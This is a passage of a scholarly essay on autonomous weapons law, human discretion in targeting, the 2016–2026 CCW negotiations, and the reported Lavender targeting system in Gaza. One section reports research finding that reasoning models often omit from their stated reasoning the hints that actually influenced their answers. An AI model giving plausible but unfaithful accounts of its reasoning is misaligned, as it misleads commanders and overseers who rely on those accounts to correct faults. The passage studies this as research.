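Shany and Shereshevsky assume that machines may come to follow the law as well as soldiers do, or better, but object to them anyway. They cite the discretion chapter as an example of the view that only human reflection can justify a decision to kill. They classify it among the arguments from dignity, although Lieblich had presented the duty of discretion as an alternative to those arguments.

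Some critics doubt that discretion marks the right distinction. If a weapon makes a lawful attack on a lawful target, they see no clear reason why a soldier's decision in the field should differ morally from the decisions of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon. The contrast is even less clear when the soldier fires at coordinates supplied by a distant command centre. MacIntosh goes further in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), comparing the deployment of a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a lawyer into a trial, since in each case we deputise an agent whom we do not then directly control.

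Lieblich answers Schmitt and Thurnher by arguing that the programmer decides too early. That answer also works here when circumstances have changed since the programmer's decision. But if the programmer foresaw the situation correctly and nothing has changed, the delay does no harm by itself, and Lieblich has to rely on respect for the individual instead.

Shany and Shereshevsky's own argument starts from the fact that humanitarian law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but never obliges them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along a parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because of the trousers. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected this story with several like it, and Shany and Shereshevsky conclude from them that people can always step outside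 their military role, which leaves the soldier some agency and gives the person targeted grounds for hope. They fear that autonomous weapons would remove this possibility and use the full force the law allows "all the time, against all legitimate targets".

Shany and Shereshevsky differ from Lieblich in valuing an unexplained change of heart, even one that comes from "sheer whim". Lieblich wants someone to consider the case properly, and administrative law condemns officials who decide on a whim. An officer who carefully considers a sleeping enemy soldier's case and then orders a strike has probably fulfilled Lieblich's duty. For Shany and Shereshevsky, it matters that the officer could have spared him for no good reason.

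Shany and Shereshevsky add two caveats. First, if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice, although states would have to meet a higher standard to justify using them. Second, engineers might build a weapon that imitates human restraint and sometimes spares people it could lawfully kill. This would weaken the argument from the permissive structure of the law. Its effect on the argument from agency is less clear, because the restraint would itself be programmed. Shany and Shereshevsky see few signs that states plan to build such a weapon.

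The second caveat may concede more than Shany and Shereshevsky intend. A state can make a weapon restrained without imitating human psychology. It can program the weapon to leave retreating soldiers alone, just as commanders already issue rules of engagement stricter than the law. Or suppose a weapon spared one lawful target in twenty at random. The people it targeted would have some hope and nobody could predict the outcome, but few people would call this mercy. So open outcomes cannot be all that Shany and Shereshevsky care about. They need an agent capable of mercy, which brings them closer to the arguments from compassion that they wanted to move beyond.

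Heller (2023) objects to those arguments in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, which challenges critiques that depend on the special value of human decision-makers. Heller argues that anyone who counts the lives compassion saves must also count the occasions when soldiers lack it and deliberately kill civilians. Bassok's account of orders raises another difficulty. International law may leave an army free not to attack, but a private ordered to carry out a lawful attack is not usually free to refuse.

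Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, draws a different lesson from the importance of emotion. He argues that lawyers should spend less time asking whether new weapons are compatible with given rules, because that question encourages them to treat law as something an algorithm could apply. He wants a law of war that has room for emotion and imagination and depends on judgment in the situation itself. Lieblich shares this concern with judgment, but he still asks a question about compatibility, namely whether a machine can perform a legal duty he identifies.

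Shany and Shereshevsky are modest about the legal basis for their view. They assume that a weapon could satisfy distinction, proportionality and precautions without direct human control, so rather than rely on Article 57 they look to the principle of humanity and, with more confidence, to the right to life in human rights law. In a 2019 comment on that right, the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, but it did not answer them.

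They also warn that if lawyers derive new duties from broad principles, governments may reason the same way from military necessity to justify more violence. They would prefer states to agree on specific rules. The warning applies to Lieblich too, since he derives a detailed duty from the two words "constant care".

### Metacognition in systems that learn and reason

Lieblich limited his conclusion to machines that cannot exercise true discretion, which he thought required metacognition. Jensen, on the other side of the debate, similarly excluded "cognitive" weapons from his analysis. Neither settled what should happen if machines began to reflect on their own reasoning.

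When a weapon's software learns from examples, its developers choose the data and the goal of training, and training adjusts a very large number of internal values that nobody writes by hand. The developers may then freeze those values, so the system still runs on an algorithm fixed in advance, but no official has decided what it should do about the school bus. In 2016 it was natural to picture the software instead as a list of instructions, which it would apply even to the bus.

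Current AI models can also reason in several steps before they answer. Such a model could recognise the bus, infer that whoever gave the order did not have children in mind, and abandon its first conclusion. Outwardly, at least, this is what Lieblich thought machines could not do, so his premise is no longer a safe generalisation about AI.

It may still describe most autonomous weapons. Sari points out that a deployed weapon has much less processing capacity than a headquarters, and he expects such weapons to perform limited tasks for the foreseeable future, such as comparing an object with a stored target profile. A drone that only does this cannot assess whether the profile suits the circumstances.

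Research is mixed on whether models can monitor their own reasoning. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. This suggests a real but unreliable ability, since the concept was not in the text the model had read and the model had to detect it from its own internal state.

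Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether models report what influences them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Models have become much more capable since then, but better answers alone do not show that a model describes more accurately how it reached them.

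These results do not make the premise defensible in its original form, because people also misreport what influenced them and Lieblich does not require soldiers to have perfect self-knowledge. The results matter more for review after an attack. If a commander asks why a weapon fired and receives a plausible explanation that omits the real cause, the commander may correct the wrong fault. The results also matter for Sari's weapon that holds fire when uncertain, because it depends on an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty.

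If machines did acquire true discretion, Lieblich could still draw a different argument from administrative law, which generally forbids officials to delegate their discretion without authority, as well as to fetter it. If a weapon really considered each case, the state would be delegating the decision to a new kind of agent, rather than using a machine to apply a decision it had already made. The question would then be whether the state had the power to delegate it. But the rule against delegation has exceptions. English courts, for example, have long allowed civil servants to take decisions in a minister's name, and Lieblich would have to explain why a sufficiently capable machine could not have a similar role.

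The justification from respect holds only in part. If the consideration that the state owes a person means close attention to that person's circumstances, a machine with true discretion could provide it, perhaps better than a tired operator with ten seconds to look at a screen. If it means that another human must take responsibility for the decision, no software improvement will be enough. But this second version no longer depends on metacognition and is very close to the dignity argument that Lieblich found incomplete.

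It also raises again his own hypothetical choice between ten deaths and six. Shany and Shereshevsky can accept the machine if it saves enough lives. A defender of the duty of discretion who relied on respect alone would have to adopt a similar threshold or accept the four extra deaths.

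## What the argument would require of human judgment, and how far the treaty debate has taken it up

Lieblich offered delegates an interpretation of phrases they were already using. They showed little sign of adopting it, although some later argued about the same issue in similar words.

### How observers recorded the 2016 talk

Lieblich argued that machines cannot exercise discretion and that people therefore must. Wareham (2016) devotes two sentences to him in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' account of the April meeting. In the first, she writes that he described the need for autonomous weapons to "exercise discretion", which on its own sounds like a call for better machines.

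In the second sentence, Wareham credits Lieblich with warning that these weapons could make states readier to go to war by seeming to reduce the risk to their own forces. Acheson (2016), in *Out from the shadows*, published the day after the session, attributes this warning in almost the same words to another speaker, Pablo Kalmanovitz. Wareham's attribution is probably a slip, since the report came out in June and drew partly on notes by Acheson's organisation. Acheson mentions Lieblich only for a concern he shared with Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, about police using a weapon programmed for armed conflict.

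Fifteen states spoke after the panel, and Wareham's summary does not indicate that any of them discussed the duty of discretion. Poland came closest, asking for an emphasis on human control over "the decision-making and not over the effects". Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), an overview by two participants, does not mention Lieblich and reports no agreement on how much human control the law requires. The meeting settled on "appropriate human involvement", which left open the question Lieblich had tried to answer.

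### Citations and similar language

On 11 April, three days before Lieblich spoke, Human Rights Watch (2016) announced a report on meaningful human control. It based its case on dignity, human empathy, accountability and compliance with the law. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, wanted people to control "individual attacks, not only of overall operations". This is close to Lieblich's position, but in 2013 Article 36 had already called for control over individual attacks.

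The announcement does not cite Lieblich and Benvenisti, whose working paper was then two years old. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) does not cite them, and neither does Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which sets out the campaign's demands for that year's talks. No known statement by a state cites them. A report from ten years of campaigning may cite them in a footnote, but these groups did not include the argument in their case to governments in 2026.

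Similar language is poor evidence of influence, because others were reading the same treaty in much the same way. The day before Lieblich's talk, according to Wareham, the lawyer Kimberley Trapp discussed precautions in attack and concluded that the complexity of the battlefield makes human control necessary. Norway said that many core rules of humanitarian law presume human judgment, and Brazil thought that Additional Protocol I seemed to have been written with human actions in mind.

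The closest match to Lieblich's argument came ten years later, in the Group of Governmental Experts' final week of talks. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records a proposal, apparently Ireland's, that people should be able to "give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system", which is much the same as what Lieblich asks for. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy, and that nobody could intervene meaningfully when an air-defence system has seconds to react. Lieblich could accept the first objection, since he thinks the law rules out autonomy in decisions to kill. The second is harder for him to answer if the incoming threat has a crew, because the system would then be making such a decision.

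### The guiding principles of 2019

The CCW's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. The second provides that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained", because accountability cannot pass to machines. Under the third, human-machine interaction "may take various forms and be implemented at various stages" of a weapon's life cycle. It should ensure compliance with the law, and its extent depends on the setting and the weapon.

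Neither principle requires anyone to consider a particular target. In the earlier road example, the officer who launched the drone can take responsibility for that decision and has interacted with the weapon at one stage of its life cycle. Schmitt and Thurnher's programmer has interacted with it at another stage. Judgment before launch therefore satisfies the 2019 principles, provided the resulting attacks are lawful.

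### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

Later drafts were more specific. The version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to comply with international law. A human had to assess the legal obligations. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could carry out by itself. They also had to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself.

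Because of that "and/or", a drone that shuts itself down after two hours could meet the last condition without anyone watching it. But the draft supported Lieblich in one respect by stating that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". This makes it harder to argue that a well-built weapon can itself owe the duty of constant care, although a state might still use the weapon to fulfil its own duty.

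In the last week of talks, the Group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgment". In the old wording, "human" could describe both nouns. United Nations transcripts show that Israel welcomed the change because people could easily read the old phrase as requiring "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". Israel said people might instead exercise judgment in designing the weapon, choosing its settings, planning the mission and deciding to activate it. Britain agreed with the change and described human mechanisms as only one part of a wider set of controls. Canada preferred the old word order but thought people could exercise control either before or during an attack.

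The ICRC's position was perhaps the most damaging to Lieblich's argument, because the ICRC itself favours strict new rules. It told the Group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Poland had asked for the opposite emphasis in 2016. If control over effects is enough, an officer who chooses an empty stretch of desert and a short time limit may have done everything the law requires before the drone takes off.

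The Group kept the new phrase in the report it adopted on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch described the provision as requiring control and human judgment "to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict". Shortly before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use.

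Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also lost its references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and that its scope shrank from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch's description of the scope seems slightly wider, since human rights law also applies in wartime. The difference matters for Lieblich's argument because his claims about arbitrary killing and about enemy soldiers depend on human rights law.

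States had also removed a rule limiting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC's working paper illustrates the rule's value with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time. A weapon with the bus on its target list may strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians, whereas a tank remains a military object. The rule would have partly substituted for Lieblich's duty, because a judgment made at launch is more likely to still be right when the weapon fires if the weapon may attack only things whose status rarely changes.

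As Israel and Türkiye read the 2026 text, judgment before launch is enough if suitable limits on area, duration and target type keep the effects lawful. The ICRC's reading leads to a similar result, but it treats such limits as a required minimum, whereas Canada did not regard the listed measures as cumulative obligations. Lieblich would accept judgment before launch only for a weapon close to the artillery shell, so a two-hour search for tanks would fail his test even in a small area.

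States did draw a line close to Lieblich's elsewhere in the report, when they described an autonomous weapon. In den Bosch explained that people have determined a "specific group of targets" if, for example, they have identified a particular formation. If they have chosen only a class of targets, and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. Lieblich similarly distinguishes the officer who picks out a mortar position from one who sends a drone to look for mortars.

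The dispute also concerned timing. Israel asked the Group to remove a reference to the moment of engagement, arguing in another United Nations transcript that once people have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made". The adopted exclusion still covers only cases in which people decide both the target and the timing. States therefore recognised that choosing a class of targets differs from choosing a specific target, and that timing matters. But they used these distinctions to describe autonomous weapons, while Lieblich uses them to decide which attacks are unlawful.

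### One strike at five levels of control

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini offer a more graduated approach in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), using a five-level scale that the roboticist Noel Sharkey developed. The table applies the scale to the earlier example, in which the drone over the valley mistakes two farmers beside a pick-up for a mortar team at 19:20.

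| Level of control | What happens at 19:20 | Does it satisfy the duty of discretion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates over the target and starts the attack | An officer finds the truck on the camera, notices the ditch and decides whether to fire | Yes, if the officer can stop the attack until the last moment |
| 2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses | The officer studies three marked trucks and may choose one or none | Yes, if the officer really examines the chosen truck |
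| 3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it | The drone marks this truck and waits | Only if the officer has the time and information to disagree |
| 4. Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | The drone will fire in 15 seconds unless the officer stops it | Not on Lieblich's reading, but perhaps on a weaker one |
| 5. Software selects and attacks without a person | The drone fires | No |

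The difference between levels 3 and 4 is that if the officer does nothing, the drone holds its fire at level 3 and attacks at level 4. An officer who lets the 15 seconds pass may have decided that the men are fighters, or may have been looking at another screen. Lieblich wants people to make the final targeting decision, and an officer's silence does not show that anyone made it.

A time-limited veto looks better under the weaker version of the duty, which requires only that someone be able to notice the exceptional case and stop the attack. An officer who had watched the truck for ten minutes could do that in 15 seconds. But if the same officer supervises eight drones, and each finds a possible target every two minutes, an alert arrives every 15 seconds on average. That leaves no spare time, and if two alerts arrive together, one will get less than 15 seconds of attention.

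According to Acheson, Heyns told the 2016 meeting that people might defer to a machine because the stakes were so high, even if they could act fast enough to override it. Heyns therefore wanted humans to control the analysis and selection of targets as well as each attack. This deference could also weaken approval at level 3, though at that level the strike does not go ahead if a distracted officer fails to approve it.

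Amoroso and Tamburrini would let the level of human control vary between weapons, but at every level they want people to perform three functions. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from leading to an indiscriminate attack, someone should be criminally responsible for what happens, and moral agents should make the decisions that affect people's lives. Because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would apply the stricter levels by default. States could permit less control only for weapons and uses they had listed in an international agreement.

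A system that shoots down unmanned rockets is an obvious candidate for an exception, and Lieblich could probably accept that exception too. The proposals differ when a crewed aircraft attacks a ship and the defenders have only seconds to respond. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, states might agree that a veto is enough. Lieblich's reading of meaningful human control has no clear exception for urgency, so it is more demanding and less likely to appeal to navies.

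"Context-appropriate" control in the Geneva drafts also varied with the weapon and the mission, but it set no default. A state could decide for itself that little control was appropriate in a given context, and Russia has insisted that each state should choose its own forms of control. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a state that wants less control to persuade the others first. This seems better if the worry is that armies will overestimate their own weapons, but under a consensus rule it could block sensible exceptions for years.

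### Decision-support systems and the war in Gaza

Decision-support software normally falls at level 2 or 3, so a person formally decides on every strike. Lieblich warned that commanders may stop exercising discretion because a machine appears to have it. He was writing about autonomous weapons, but the warning applies at least as well to this software, because its recommendations can look as if someone had thought them through carefully.

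The best-known case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their account in +972 Magazine in April 2024. They said that Lavender rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects in the early weeks of the war. They also said that a check of several hundred cases found that about 10 per cent were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

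The Israeli military disputed this. It acknowledged having a database of intelligence on members of armed groups, but said it was not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants and said that its rules required analysts to "conduct independent examinations" of whether each target was lawful. Both sides therefore agree that a database exists and that software assists analysts. The 20-second checks, the error rate and the role of Lavender's ratings remain allegations, though they come from several people who said they had taken part.

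If the allegations are accurate, the approvals were not discretion in Lieblich's sense. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. More importantly, checking only that the target is male would miss other mistakes, such as the software confusing a male civilian with a militant of the same name. Whoever set the rating needed to enter the list would in effect have decided that civilian's case before anyone had considered it.

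In effect, the military defends its practice as professional discretion, saying that trained analysts use software as one tool among others and remain free to reject its output. If that is accurate, a quick final approval need not be a problem, just as a judge can sign an order in seconds after reading the file the night before. The speed of approval matters less than whether somebody examined evidence about the particular person and could have reached a different answer. A written rule requiring analysts to do so is some evidence that they did, but records of how often they rejected recommendations, and why, would be much better evidence.

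Shany and Shereshevsky's argument from the freedom to hold fire gives a reason to treat decision-support systems differently from autonomous weapons, because an officer can still refuse a recommendation. But an officer who sees only a name and a rating for 20 seconds is unlikely to show mercy.

Lieblich also requires that discretion continue until the last moment. Abraham's sources said that the military often bombed suspects at home at night, that a separate system alerted it when a suspect arrived, and that hours could pass between the alert and the strike. In some cases, they said, the bomb killed a family after the suspect had left. To meet Lieblich's standard in such a case, someone would have to check shortly before the bomb fell who was in the house, and have the authority to call off the strike, even if an analyst had already spent a week on careful study.
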